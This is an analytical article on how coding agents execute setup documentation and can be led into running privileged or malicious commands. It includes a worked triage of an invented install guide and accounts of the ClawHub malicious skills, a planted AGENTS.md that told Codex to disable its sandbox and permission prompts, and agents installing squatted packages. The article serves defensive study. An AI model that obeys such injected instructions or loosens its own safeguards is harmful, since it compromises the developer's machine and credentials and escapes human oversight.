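# Setup instructions that lead coding agents to run privileged commands

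## How coding agents turn setup documentation into commands

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files and runs commands to carry out a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs and write features, and also to set up a project before that work begins. Setup means installing the other software the project needs, filling in its configuration and checking that it runs.

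Software projects usually come with setup documentation, which may be a README (the introductory file at the top of most projects), an install guide on a website, or a list of dependencies (the outside packages that the project's code relies on). When a developer tells a coding agent to set up a project, the agent reads this text and runs the commands in it on the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions. Most of the commands are harmless, but some use administrator rights, make lasting changes to the machine, or install code from a source that nobody has checked. Such commands can come from an old or careless guide as well as a malicious one.

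### Model and harness

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model tools, runs its commands and determines when to ask the developer first. Anthropic writes that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." UT Austin's 2026 course slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, add the operating system as a third layer. The model picks the next step, and the harness checks that step against its policy and passes it to the operating system, which starts the process. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs the tool. The slides list the belief that the model runs tools directly as a common misunderstanding.

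The layers work in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the developer's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the developer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a final answer. The programmer Simon Willison summarizes the design as "LLM + system prompt + tools in a loop", where the system prompt is the standing instructions.

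*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes this more formally. The model reads the context (the transcript so far) and emits a proposal (*t*, **a**), where *t* is a tool and **a** its arguments. The harness executes the proposal and adds the observation *o* to the context. The paper sorts tools by effect into those that read files, write files and execute commands. Executing commands is by far the broadest effect, since an unrestricted shell command can reach the network, read secrets or install packages. It is also the effect that a setup job needs most.

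### From the README to a finished install

Suppose a developer opens a small web project and types "set up this project". The README lists three commands: `pnpm install` to download the dependencies, `pnpm dev` to start the site locally and `pnpm test` to run the tests.

The model's first output is probably a request to list the files. The harness runs it and appends the list to the context. The list includes a README, so the model requests its contents, which the harness adds a few lines below the developer's request. The model then outputs a tool call for `pnpm install`, the first command listed in the README, which is a sensible continuation of both texts. No separate program extracts approved steps from the README.

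The harness checks its permission settings before anything runs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a Manual mode, in which the harness prompts the developer before shell commands, and an Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Interactive terminal sessions now start in Auto mode. Suppose the install runs but fails because the machine has the wrong version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The error message goes into the context, and the model proposes installing another version, using a command that wasn't in the README. The model then retries the install, runs the tests, starts the site and reports that the project works. The operating system may have started a dozen processes in response to one sentence from the developer. In the UT Austin slides, a two-sentence request for a bug fix starts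 six.

Whether a coding agent runs a command it finds in a README depends on the request. In Bolin's worked example, a developer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a README. The agent opens the file and finds a command near the top that installs Codex for the whole user account or machine, outside the project folder. The agent doesn't run the command because adding a diagram doesn't require it. If the developer had asked it to "set up this project", running the command would have been an obvious next step.

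### Which texts reach the agent, and when

A README enters the context only when the model requests it. Bouras and colleagues point out that any contributor to the project can change it. It also may not contain the whole procedure. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, found that agents follow links from a README to other files and carry out the instructions in them, so the instructions an agent follows during an install may be several documents away from the one the developer glanced at.

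Coding agents read agent instruction files without being asked. The most common format is AGENTS.md, "a README for agents" that more than 60,000 open-source projects use, according to its website. Its sample file starts with the same three setup commands as the example above. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads these files before doing any work. It starts with a personal file from the developer's home directory, then takes at most one file from each folder from the project's root down to the current directory. It joins them into one text, up to 32 KiB by default, in which later parts override earlier ones.

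Bouras and colleagues treat the user's request and private settings as trusted and anything from the repository as untrusted. Codex, however, joins the developer's personal instruction file with the repository's files, which a stranger may have written, and separates them with blank lines. In Bolin's account, it places such combined instructions in a message with the role "user", the same role as the developer's own request. (Roles indicate to the model how much weight a message should have.) A README, by contrast, reaches the model as the output of a tool.

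A skill is a folder containing SKILL.md, a document that teaches an agent one task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill at startup, reads the full document when the task seems to call for it, and opens other files in the folder as needed. The folder may also hold scripts, which the agent can run without loading their contents into the context, so the model may run code it has never read.

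Agents can also get setup instructions from web pages. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's tool for fetching pages usually has a separate model call read the page, and the agent receives that call's answer instead of the page itself. An agent that downloads the page with an ordinary shell command gets the raw text. Command output is another source of instructions, though few people think of it as documentation. An installer that fails will often print a suggested fix, which the model reads as further instructions for completing the setup.

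### What a command can reach without sudo

On Linux and macOS, every process runs under a user account, and the operating system checks that account's rights whenever the process opens a file. The root account can change nearly everything on the machine, and a command that runs with root's rights is called a privileged command. `sudo` runs a command as another user, root by default, usually after asking for a password. Install guides typically use it for steps that write to system folders or install software for all users.

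A command without `sudo` can still be unsafe, because both the agent and the commands it starts run as the developer. Anthropic writes in its guide, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." This includes reading the developer's SSH keys, the files that prove the developer's identity to servers and code-hosting sites. *Permissions for .ssh folder and key files* (2020) gives 600 as the proper setting for private keys. The three digits set the permissions for the owner, the owner's group and everyone else; 6 means read and write, and 0 means no access. This setting keeps other accounts out but doesn't stop a program that the owner starts, because the operating system gives that program the owner's permissions. On Linux, Claude Code keeps its own credentials in a file with the same setting.

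University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that a shell command can reach authentication keys and protected university data if no restrictions are configured. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* reports that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer, however it was configured. A harness can confine commands in a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and system functions a process can reach. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off by default. According to Anthropic's documentation in May 2026, even sandboxed commands could by default read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. Outside the sandbox, a shell command that the developer approves can write anywhere the developer's account can, including outside the project folder.

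### Three kinds of privilege escalation

Privilege escalation means gaining rights that the developer did not mean to give. The term usually refers to going from an ordinary user to root. Setup documentation can cause this by putting `sudo` in front of a command that doesn't need it. If the machine asks for a password, the developer has a chance to notice.

An agent can also give a README's author the use of the developer's permissions, even without root access. The author has no access to the developer's computer, but if an agent runs a command from the README, the command runs with the developer's permissions. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also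 name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. The code for writing debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler extra rights. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user had no token for the billing file, so could not have directed the compiler to write there. Bouras and colleagues see the same structure in coding agents, where the harness has the user's privileges and the model names the files and programs to act on. They call this ambient authority, meaning that naming a file or program is enough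 to act on it.

The remaining kind takes place inside the harness, where an agent that starts out restricted may gain wider permissions because something changed the rules it runs under. Anthropic warns in its sandbox documentation that if a developer switches off the sandbox's file restrictions while commands run without prompts, a command can alter the shell's startup files or Claude Code's own settings and so widen its access on the next run. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a setting in a project's files could also override a developer's personal ban on rerunning blocked commands outside the sandbox. When a harness divides work among sub-agents under one shared policy, a sub-agent may have permissions that only another one needs. For example, the sub-agent that runs the tests can also edit the source code, though its job doesn't require it.

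### Why a document that the agent should follow is the hard case

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent acts for whoever wrote them. Greshake and colleagues described it in 2023 and showed that instructions hidden in web pages and documents could take over a conversation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job candidate who hides an order to approve the application in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. Engineers found a proper fix for SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, because a database engine can keep instructions apart from data. A language model can't enforce that separation because it predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. David C suspects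 that there may never be a complete fix.

Still, instructions to the reader are unusual in a CV, so a defender can look for them. Some developers train models to discount instructions inside data, or run a classifier over incoming text to catch them. In a setup document, instructions are expected. The developer has asked the agent to follow the document, and READMEs are normally full of commands, so an added command looks like another step. Kao and colleagues call this the Trusted Executor Dilemma and attribute it to the design of instruction-following agents, not to a bug in any one of them. They add that these agents have terminal and network access, which makes a mistake more harmful than it would be for a browsing agent in a sandbox.

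Some otherwise sensible rules for limiting agents don't work well for project setup. The AGENTS.md website says that an explicit request in the chat overrides the file, but "set up this project" doesn't conflict with anything a setup file could contain. David C recommends a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This works well for email, but an agent reading a stranger's README couldn't install anything, because the stranger has no rights on the machine. Capabilities have a milder version of the same problem. Bouras and colleagues fix an agent's permissions before it reads any file contents, but concede that an injection can still misuse authority the agent was deliberately given. For a setup job, that authority has to include permission to install software,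 which gives an injection a lot to misuse.

Kao and colleagues also assume an attacker who wants private data, but many bad setup instructions involve no attacker. A five-year-old guide with a needless `sudo` contains no injection to detect, and the loop processes it like any other guide. With or without an attacker, the developer, or whatever checks commands on the developer's behalf, has to examine the command itself to see what it changes, where its code comes from and whether this project needs it.

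## Sorting the steps of an install guide by what they change

Footpath is an invented web application on which a walking club posts its outings, with photos and maps. Its install guide is honest and harmless, and a developer has asked a coding agent to follow it on an ordinary Linux laptop. The guide has nine steps:

1. Create a virtual environment, a folder called `.venv` that holds this project's Python packages.
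2. Install the packages in the lock file, which gives an exact version and a checksum for each one.
3. Install libvips, an image-processing library, with `sudo apt install`.
4. Download the hosting company's install script with `curl` and pipe it straight into a shell, which installs the company's command-line tool.
5. Install the club's map package from the club's own package index (a server from which an installer downloads packages), as an addition to the public index.
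6. Add the tool's folder to `PATH` in `~/.profile`, a file that the shell reads at login.
7. Add the developer's account to the `docker` group, so that the database can run in a container.
8. Register the program that resizes photos as a background service that starts with the computer.
9. Add a rule to the project's Claude Code settings that allows every shell command without a prompt.

| Step | Rights | What it can reach | Does it persist? | How to undo it | Less privileged alternative |
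|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Virtual environment | Developer | The project folder | In the project only | Delete `.venv` | None needed |
| 2. Locked packages | Developer | `.venv`, plus all the developer's files if a package runs code while installing | In the project, unless install code writes elsewhere | Delete `.venv` and anything written elsewhere | Accept only prebuilt packages |
| 3. System library | Root | The whole machine | Yes, for all users | `sudo apt remove` | A Python package with the library built in |
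| 4. Vendor script | Developer, or root if the script calls `sudo` | All the developer's files | Usually | The vendor's uninstall steps, if there are any | A fixed version, checked and kept in the project folder |
| 5. Extra index | Developer | The same as step 2, with code from a second server | The package does; the index does only if saved in a settings file | Rebuild `.venv` without it | Tie the map package to the club's index |
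| 6. Profile line | Developer | Every later login session | Yes | Delete the line and log in again | Run the tool by its full path |
| 7. Docker group | Root to join, root-level access afterwards | The whole machine | Yes | Leave the group and sign out completely | Docker's rootless mode |
| 8. Background service | Root to register, and root to run unless its file names another user | The whole machine | Yes, across restarts | Disable the service and delete its file | Start the program by hand |
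| 9. Agent settings | Developer | Every later shell command the agent runs in this project | Yes | Delete the rule | Approve single commands |

### Why honest guides ask for such steps

Most of these steps solve an ordinary problem. Footpath's photo code relies on a C library, and `apt` puts libraries in system folders that only root can change. The map package isn't on the public index, so the guide has to name another index. The profile line is needed because a shell looks for programs only in the folders that `PATH` lists. Claude Code's installer can also run into this problem. Anthropic explains that it puts the program in `~/.local/bin` and, if that folder isn't in `PATH`, prints the fix and leaves the user to apply it.

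The Docker daemon, the background program that manages containers, runs as root, and by default other users have to type `sudo` before every `docker` command. Docker's own Linux instructions describe how to avoid this by adding the user to the `docker` group. A background service makes sense on a server, where the photo program has to restart after a power cut. Somebody trying Footpath on a laptop doesn't need one, but the guide has the same steps for both.

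Even the change to the agent's settings follows an accepted practice. Anthropic lets developers put permission settings under version control so that a whole team can share a rule, such as one that allows the test command. Footpath's rule is much broader than it needs to be.

The piped script is popular because one line works on many systems. Anthropic's *Advanced setup* recommends this method for installing Claude Code on macOS and Linux, while the alternatives on the same page need separate instructions for each package manager. Anthropic also documents that Claude Code's auto mode blocks downloading and executing code this way by default. I don't think the two positions conflict, because a person who goes to Anthropic's website to install its program has chosen to trust Anthropic, while an agent that finds a similar line in a README has only the README as evidence that the script belongs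 there.

### What a step can do without sudo

Six of the nine steps run without `sudo`, but the developer's own rights are enough to do serious damage. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a case in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. According to the diagnosis, the agent ran a command to delete three project folders and accidentally included `~/`, the user's home directory. The command didn't use `sudo`. Anthropic says that no allow rule can now approve recognized deletions of critical paths in Claude Code's auto mode.

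Installing packages can also run code. Claude Code's npm package is a harmless example. After downloading the package, npm runs a script from it that copies the real program into place. A lock file determines which code the developer gets, but doesn't show what that code does. The extra index also gives pip another source for packages, because pip searches every index with equal priority and takes the best version it finds, as PyPA's *pip install* explains.

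Sometimes the install method that needs root is the better-checked one. Installing Claude Code from Anthropic's `apt` repository requires `sudo`, but the user first compares the signing key's fingerprint with the published one, and `apt` then verifies the signatures automatically. The piped script doesn't need root, but the shell starts running it before anyone has read it. The program it installs also updates itself in the background, so next month's version may not be the one the developer looked at. A signature doesn't guarantee that a package is harmless, though, and a bad package that `apt` installs as root can do more damage than a bad script in the developer's account.

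A user-level install that takes one command can take more work to undo. Anthropic lists six places in the home directory where the Claude Code installer writes on macOS and Linux. Even if the user chooses to remove all settings, the removal commands in Anthropic's setup guide delete only four of them, leaving a folder of lock files and a download cache. These leftovers are harmless, and the installer is well documented. With an undocumented script, the developer would have to work out where it had written files.

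The `docker` group is the clearest case of root access without `sudo`. Joining the group takes one `sudo` command, and after that `docker` commands don't need `sudo`. Docker explains that a user can start a container in which the host's entire file system appears as a folder, and the container can then change those files without restriction. Every process in the developer's login session gets this power, including the coding agent and any install script it runs. If the developer leaves the group, running processes keep their membership until the developer signs out completely. Opening a new terminal isn't enough.

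Docker also describes a setup in which the user enters a group password to open a shell with Docker access. This keeps other programs in the session away from the daemon, but Docker warns that it isn't a security boundary against malicious code running as the user. Such code can alter the shell's configuration or a script, then gain access when the user enters the password. The profile line in step 6 matters for the same reason. Footpath's line is harmless, but a program that can edit `~/.profile` can affect commands the developer runs much later, perhaps with `sudo`.

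Step 9 changes only a file in the project folder, but that change removes the check on everything else. Anthropic notes that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. A sentence in a README can therefore change only what the model tries to do, while a line in the settings file can change what Claude Code allows. Narrower rules may also cover more than they seem to, because some tools take another command as their argument. For example, a rule that allows `devbox run` followed by anything also allows it to run a command that deletes files.

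Claude Code partly protects against settings that arrive with a project. According to Anthropic, a project's settings file can't start a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks. Claude Code also drops blanket shell rules like Footpath's when a session enters auto mode, but restores them afterward. The rule in step 9 therefore does the most harm in Manual mode, where it turns off the permission prompts.

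### The Claude Code updater fault of March 2025

Some guides use `sudo` to get past an error when the step doesn't need root. When a developer installs an npm package globally, so that its commands work outside any one project, npm may try to write to a folder owned by root and fail with the error `EACCES`. Adding `sudo` gets rid of the error, but npm's documentation instead recommends reinstalling npm with a version manager or telling npm to use a folder in the home directory. For tools needed only occasionally, it suggests `npx`, which runs a package's command without a global install. Anthropic tells users not to install Claude Code with `sudo npm install -g`, because of permission problems and security risks.

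Techzine's *Bug in Claude Code led to faltering hardware*, which draws on users' reports on GitHub, describes a fault in Claude Code's automatic updater in March 2025, shortly after the program's launch. If users had installed Claude Code with root rights, the updater's commands could modify system directories that are normally off limits. Some machines became unstable or crashed, and users had to start a separate rescue system to repair the file permissions. The article describes no damage to hardware, despite its headline. Anthropic removed the commands from Claude Code and added a link to a troubleshooting guide.

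As of July 2025, Anthropic's *Common installation issues* had recovery steps for the same sort of damage. They are for systems where a command has made an ordinary user the owner of `/usr`, the directory that holds most installed programs, including `sudo`. `sudo` works only if its file belongs to root and has the setuid bit, a permission that makes the operating system run a program with its owner's rights. Once the ownership changes, `sudo` stops working, so the user can't use it to repair the system. Instead, the user has to restart in recovery mode or from a USB drive, give `/usr` back to root and restore the setuid bit on seven programs. The page doesn't name the updater as a cause, so that link comes from Techzine's account. Techzine doesn't say how many machines were affected, and we can't tell from this case how common such damage is.

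It does show how rights granted during setup can matter later. The faulty commands came from the vendor these users had meant to trust, not from an attacker. On an ordinary account, the operating system would have blocked the updater from changing root's directories, and the user would have seen an error message. A needless `sudo` in an old install guide exposes users in the same way to any mistakes the software's developers make afterwards.

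### Run freely, run in a sandbox, or ask a person

One kind of step should go to a person wherever it makes its changes: a step that alters the agent's own permissions or switches off a safety check. Footpath's ninth step belongs here. So would a `pip` command with the option `--break-system-packages`, which lets pip modify a Python installation that the operating system manages. The other steps can go through three tests, in this order:

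1. Run the step freely if it changes only the project folder, if deleting what it created would undo it, and if the only outside code it runs is what a trusted project's lock file specifies.
2. Otherwise, run it only in a sandbox, provided that it can do its job there without root rights on the real machine or access to the developer's home directory.
3. Have a person decide on everything that remains.

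Creating the virtual environment passes the first test. So does installing the locked packages, if the developer already trusts Footpath. If the project is a stranger's, the packages should be installed in a sandbox, because the stranger also wrote the lock file. This is stricter than Claude Code's auto mode, which by default allows installing dependencies listed in lock files or manifests. A manifest lists packages but may leave their versions open.

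The vendor script and the map package go in the sandbox because both run third-party code that the lock file doesn't cover, and the vendor's tool and the package can both work there. Footpath then has to run in the sandbox too, because the map package's code runs again whenever the application starts. If the developer wants the vendor's tool on the real machine, a person should decide that separately.

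The system library, the profile line, the Docker group and the background service all change the machine itself, so a person decides on them as well. That person needs to see the full command, including its arguments, because a command that deletes `.venv` and one that deletes both `.venv` and `~/` look much alike in a summary. A line such as `make setup` may run a dozen commands, each of which needs sorting. If nobody has read the script behind it, the line counts as unknown code and runs in the sandbox.

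If the agent follows Footpath's guide as written, the developer has to answer five questions, which is a lot for a walking club's website. The agent can avoid most of them by trying the alternatives in the table first. It can use a Python package with the image library built in and add it to the lock file, call the vendor's tool by its full path, start the photo program by hand, and leave the permission settings alone. The developer then only has to decide whether it's worth setting up Docker's rootless mode for Footpath.

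## Documented cases of harmful setup instructions

The hosting company's install script in Footpath's guide was safe only because the company was honest. In early 2026, attackers put similar-looking steps into hundreds of skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. SC Media describes OpenClaw, formerly Moltbot and Clawdbot, as an open-source agent that became popular as a personal and professional assistant. OpenClaw does more than code, but its skills work much like a coding agent's.

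### False prerequisites on ClawHub

Many legitimate skills need another program, so a list of prerequisites looks normal. Each of the malicious skills offered something useful, but a program it listed as a prerequisite was actually malware or downloaded malware.

VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that no engine flagged. Its ZIP file contained almost no code, but according to the skill's text, users on both Windows and macOS first had to download and run outside code. Antivirus engines look for harmful code in the file they are given, and here that code was on a third party's server. VirusTotal caught the skill with a tool that analyzes the behavior a skill describes. A repository that Mozilla's 0DIN used in a June 2026 demonstration also contained no malicious code for a scan to find.

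Snyk, which sells software security tools, describes a similar attack from the user's perspective, in which the skill posed as a Google integration. The agent downloads the skill with the user's consent, reads it and reports that it needs a certain utility. It shows the download link from the skill's documentation and asks the user to run the installer. The user copies the command into a terminal, which gives the attacker control of what happens next.

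In Snyk's sequence, the user runs the command instead of the agent, which bypasses most of the harness's protections. A harness can check the agent's tool calls but not a command the user pastes into an ordinary terminal, so that command runs without a permission prompt or sandbox. 1Password, the maker of a password manager, points out that an agent without shell access can still do harm by summarizing a malicious prerequisite as "the standard install step". Because the user hears about the step from a tool they trust, they have less reason to check the document it came from. An agent with shell access may run the command itself without involving the user.

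Researchers describe the attack differently depending on whether they focus on the agent or the person using it. Levi, who found nine malicious skills from a single publisher on February 1, 2026, calls it the first documented supply chain attack built to compromise agents through their context window. VirusTotal calls the Yahoo Finance skill a "social engineering wrapper", a much older technique in which the attacker persuades a person to run a program. Both descriptions seem partly right, because the same sentence in a skill file can work on an agent with a shell or a person with a terminal, and the attacker doesn't need to know which will read it.

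Unit 42 reports that the security company Trend Micro separately confirmed ClawHub skills that distributed Atomic macOS Stealer. This infostealer searches a computer for passwords, keys and login tokens and sends them to the attacker. A sponsored article by 1Password in Cybersecurity Dive explains why an agent's user is a good target. If the agent keeps its keys, transcripts and long-term memory as plain text in well-known folders, an infostealer can take them all in seconds, without root rights.

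### Counting the malicious skills

The best-known figure comes from the security firm Koi, whose researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw assistant to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They classed 341 of the skills, or about 12%, as malicious. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Koi attributed 335 of these to what appeared to be one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

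If a single group published 98% of the malicious skills, the 12% mostly measures how much that group uploaded in a few weeks, not the share of skill authors who were malicious. The figure could rise or fall sharply whenever the group uploaded another batch or the marketplace removed one.

On February 16, Koi updated its count of malicious skills to 824, more than double its earlier figure. ClawHub had nearly quadrupled to more than 10,700 skills, so if Koi scanned all of it, the malicious share fell to just under 8%. The campaign also spread into every existing category of skill and about 25 new ones, including coding agents, PDF tools and fake security scanners. The fake scanners are especially troublesome because careful users are more likely than careless ones to install them.

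Estimates other than Koi's range from 2% malicious, in the academic audit *ClawdPwned*, to 17%, a figure Unit 42 attributes to the security company Bitdefender.

The number of people the attackers reached is less clear. Levi's nine skills had about 6,880 downloads in total. In a Cybersecurity Dive article, 1Password reported that the most downloaded skill on ClawHub at the time, one for Twitter, delivered malware. This is worrying because, as 1Password also notes, people treat a high download count as a sign that a skill is legitimate. But download counts don't show how many people were infected, because a user or agent still has to carry out the prerequisite after downloading the skill.

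### The instruction file in a Downloads folder

Unlike a ClawHub skill, which a user chooses to install, harmful instructions can also come from a file that nobody seems to have chosen. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, describes an alert from a customer's computer, where the firm's software had stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious npm package called `function-color`. The firm traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's `~/Downloads` folder, which looked like ordinary engineering notes. Nobody at the customer had put the file there or knew how it had arrived.

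Forever Security says it blocked the install before any code ran, which makes this a near miss. The agent had already accepted the instruction, and only a separate program on the machine stopped the install.

When Codex can't find a project's root, it looks for AGENTS.md in the current directory, so if a developer starts it in Downloads, it reads any AGENTS.md in that folder. Claude Code traditionally reads CLAUDE.md, but Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, reports that since September it has also read AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md.

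A project folder normally contains files that the developer wrote or deliberately fetched, but a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and can set its name and contents. Forever Security argues that this used to be harmless because operating systems ask the user before running a program from the internet. A text file doesn't trigger that check. It becomes dangerous only when an agent treats its text as instructions, and by then the operating system registers only an ordinary program reading a document.

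#### What the file called for

Marc David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) describes the instructions in more detail. They came near the end of a long document. The agent was to add an entry to Codex's personal settings file, so that Codex would start an extra program whenever it launched. That entry would run the command that installed the package, outside Codex's control. The agent was also to open a second Codex session with the permission prompts and the sandbox switched off.

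This is privilege escalation inside the harness. The attacker didn't need to defeat Codex's protections if the agent would turn them off, and changing the settings file didn't require root. The settings file applies to the whole account, so the entry would load in later sessions in any folder, even after AGENTS.md was deleted from Downloads. If the install that Forever Security blocked came through this entry, Codex had already changed its own settings by the time of the alert, and the customer still had to remove the entry even though the package never ran.

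#### What Forever Security's tests add

The firm then ran the attacker's file, unchanged, on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Marc David reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts replaced the real package with a harmless one that opened a calculator, and the firm ran the real package once.

For Claude Code, Forever Security wrote a CLAUDE.md meant to send the agent's traffic through a server the firm controlled. A login token leaked in about half of these tests. The two rates can't establish the firm's finding that Claude is harder to fool than Codex, though it may be true, because they come from different documents with different aims, one written by a criminal and the other by a security firm. An agent might accept one harmful change more readily than another.

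The tests show that the file could work, but not how it reached the customer. The firm built a page that saves an AGENTS.md file to a visitor's Downloads folder, and BleepingComputer, a security news site, tried the page and received a harmless version. According to Marc David's summary, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without a prompt by default but displayed a download notification, while Brave showed a prompt first. This delivery method therefore has some outside confirmation, but a real attacker may have used another route, and the download is a little less silent than Forever Security suggests.

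Marc David, citing earlier research by Checkmarx and CloudSEK, reports that the package belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows systems. But the instructions in the planted file relied on a program that comes with macOS. It isn't clear what the package would have done on a Mac, or whether whoever wrote the file had thought about it.

#### How common the exposure is

Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that the firm also counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started from that folder.

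These numbers are less alarming than they look. The customers are organizations, so a company with a thousand developers counts if one of them once asked an agent to tidy up the Downloads folder. Without a total number of sessions, the 1,300 sessions can't show how common the habit is, and they concern Claude Code, while the planted file targeted Codex. The post also uses "half" in two ways. Its summary for security managers says that half the companies measured had employees running these assistants, whereas the technical summary says that about half of customers run one inside Downloads. Both could be true if nearly every company with such assistants has somebody who starts one there, but the firm may also have used one measurement for two different claims.

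Cornelißen notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents. In its post, the company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents behaved as designed. That conclusion suits a company whose product runs alongside the agent, and it seems too strong. A harness could refuse to load instruction files from Downloads, or ask before following one that the developer has never opened. Either measure would have dealt with this file, though it would not solve prompt injection in general.

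### Official documentation that names unclaimed packages

In both cases above, an attacker wrote the instructions. Research reported in August 2026 involved instructions on companies' own websites that no attacker had tampered with.

Many sites now publish a file called `llms.txt`, sometimes with a longer `llms-full.txt`, which gives AI agents a plain version of the site's documentation. In *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, Heaton (2026) reports that researcher Alon Hertz scanned 6,214 live domains of defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 such files. On 120 of the sites, one file named software packages or internet domains that nobody had registered. Those 120 files contained 227 install commands, mostly of a kind that developers would run without hesitation.

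An unclaimed package name is dangerous because public package indexes generally let anyone register it. If a company's documentation tells developers to install a package that doesn't exist, the command fails with an error. Once a stranger registers the name and uploads some code, the same command succeeds without any change to the documentation, and the company may never notice. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* treats this as a new form of squatting, in which outdated or hallucinated documentation supplies the names.

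Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages under them that sent a signal when installed. The first signal came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour. Dozens more followed, from other large firms and from startups. The packages also recorded which process had started each install, and those processes were the coding agents Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

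This case is hard to classify because Hertz wasn't an attacker and the packages did no damage, but they ran on real corporate machines whose owners hadn't agreed to a test. "Field experiment" is probably the fairest description. Nobody arranged the task or chose the model, so it is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration would be that agents install such packages in ordinary work. If an attacker had controlled the packages, they could have stolen credentials each time they sent a signal.

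The experiment recorded only installs, not agents that read the same documentation and left the package alone, so the install rate is unknown. Dozens of installs might have come from most of the agents that saw the names or from a tiny fraction of them. A record of the process doesn't show whether a developer had approved the command. It also doesn't by itself prove which text the agent had read, since a model can come up with a plausible package name on its own.

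About 2% of the sites that Hertz scanned were affected, but they undermine the common advice to follow only official documentation. A developer who checked the site's address, certificate and company name would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was at the package index, where the name given in the documentation had no owner.

### An agent that was only asked to review code

In all these cases, someone wanted to install or use something. Bolin's example of Codex editing a README suggested that a narrower request gives some protection, because the agent had no reason to run the install command it came across. An AI Now Institute demonstration by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf shows that this protection has limits. They showed that when an agent checks an untrusted codebase or outside library for security problems, an attacker could use it to run code on the machine of whoever requested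 the review. Companies advertise such reviews as a good use of agents in cyber defense.

The attack didn't require setup documentation, so it differs somewhat from the other cases. It is still relevant because a cautious developer might ask an agent to inspect a stranger's project before installing it. If that agent has a shell and the developer's permissions, the inspection can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The institute has no security product to sell, but it does take the position that such weaknesses call into question whether agents can ever be fit for safety-critical and national security work.

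### How many cases needed root?

| Case | Status | What the instructions called for | What ran, and with which rights | Root needed? | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub skills, early 2026 | Attack in the wild | Download and run a false prerequisite | Malware, including an infostealer, with the user's rights | No | Several security firms, Levi and *ClawdPwned* |
| File in a customer's Downloads folder, October 2026 | Near miss | Change Codex's settings and install a malicious package | Codex, with the user's rights; the package was blocked | No | Forever Security only |
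| Test of the same file on Codex | Demonstration | The same | Usually a calculator; the real package once, in a virtual machine | No | Forever Security only |
| Test of another file on Claude Code | Demonstration | Send the agent's traffic to the firm's server | Claude Code, which leaked a login token in about half of tests | No | Forever Security only |
| Unclaimed package names, August 2026 | Field experiment | Install packages that had no owner | Harmless packages, with the rights of the account running the agent | No | Hertz, as told by Heaton and TechRadar |

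None of these cases required root rights, because the developer's own rights were enough. A developer who relied on the `sudo` password prompt as a warning would therefore have had no warning. The March 2025 fault in Claude Code's updater was different, because it damaged system directories only when users had installed the program with root rights.

Root steps in install guides still matter. Security firms look for malware, and attackers who write it mostly want credentials, which they can get without root. If a needless `sudo` in an old guide breaks someone's laptop, it is more likely to lead to a GitHub complaint than a research post like ClawHavoc. The published cases therefore cover theft in much more detail than ordinary damage, which they rarely mention.

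Much of this evidence comes from firms with a commercial interest in it, which matters more for some cases than for others. The existence of malicious skills on ClawHub is about as well established as anything here, since rival firms, an individual researcher and an academic audit all found them. But some of the agreement is less independent than it appears. Unit 42, which cites Koi's count, is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which has since acquired Koi and now sells its product (*A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security*, 2026). The Downloads case has much weaker support. Others have documented the malicious package and tried the download page, but only the firm that sells the protection has reported the file on the customer's machine, the blocked install and the success rates.

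## Vetting skill files and documentation before an agent reads them

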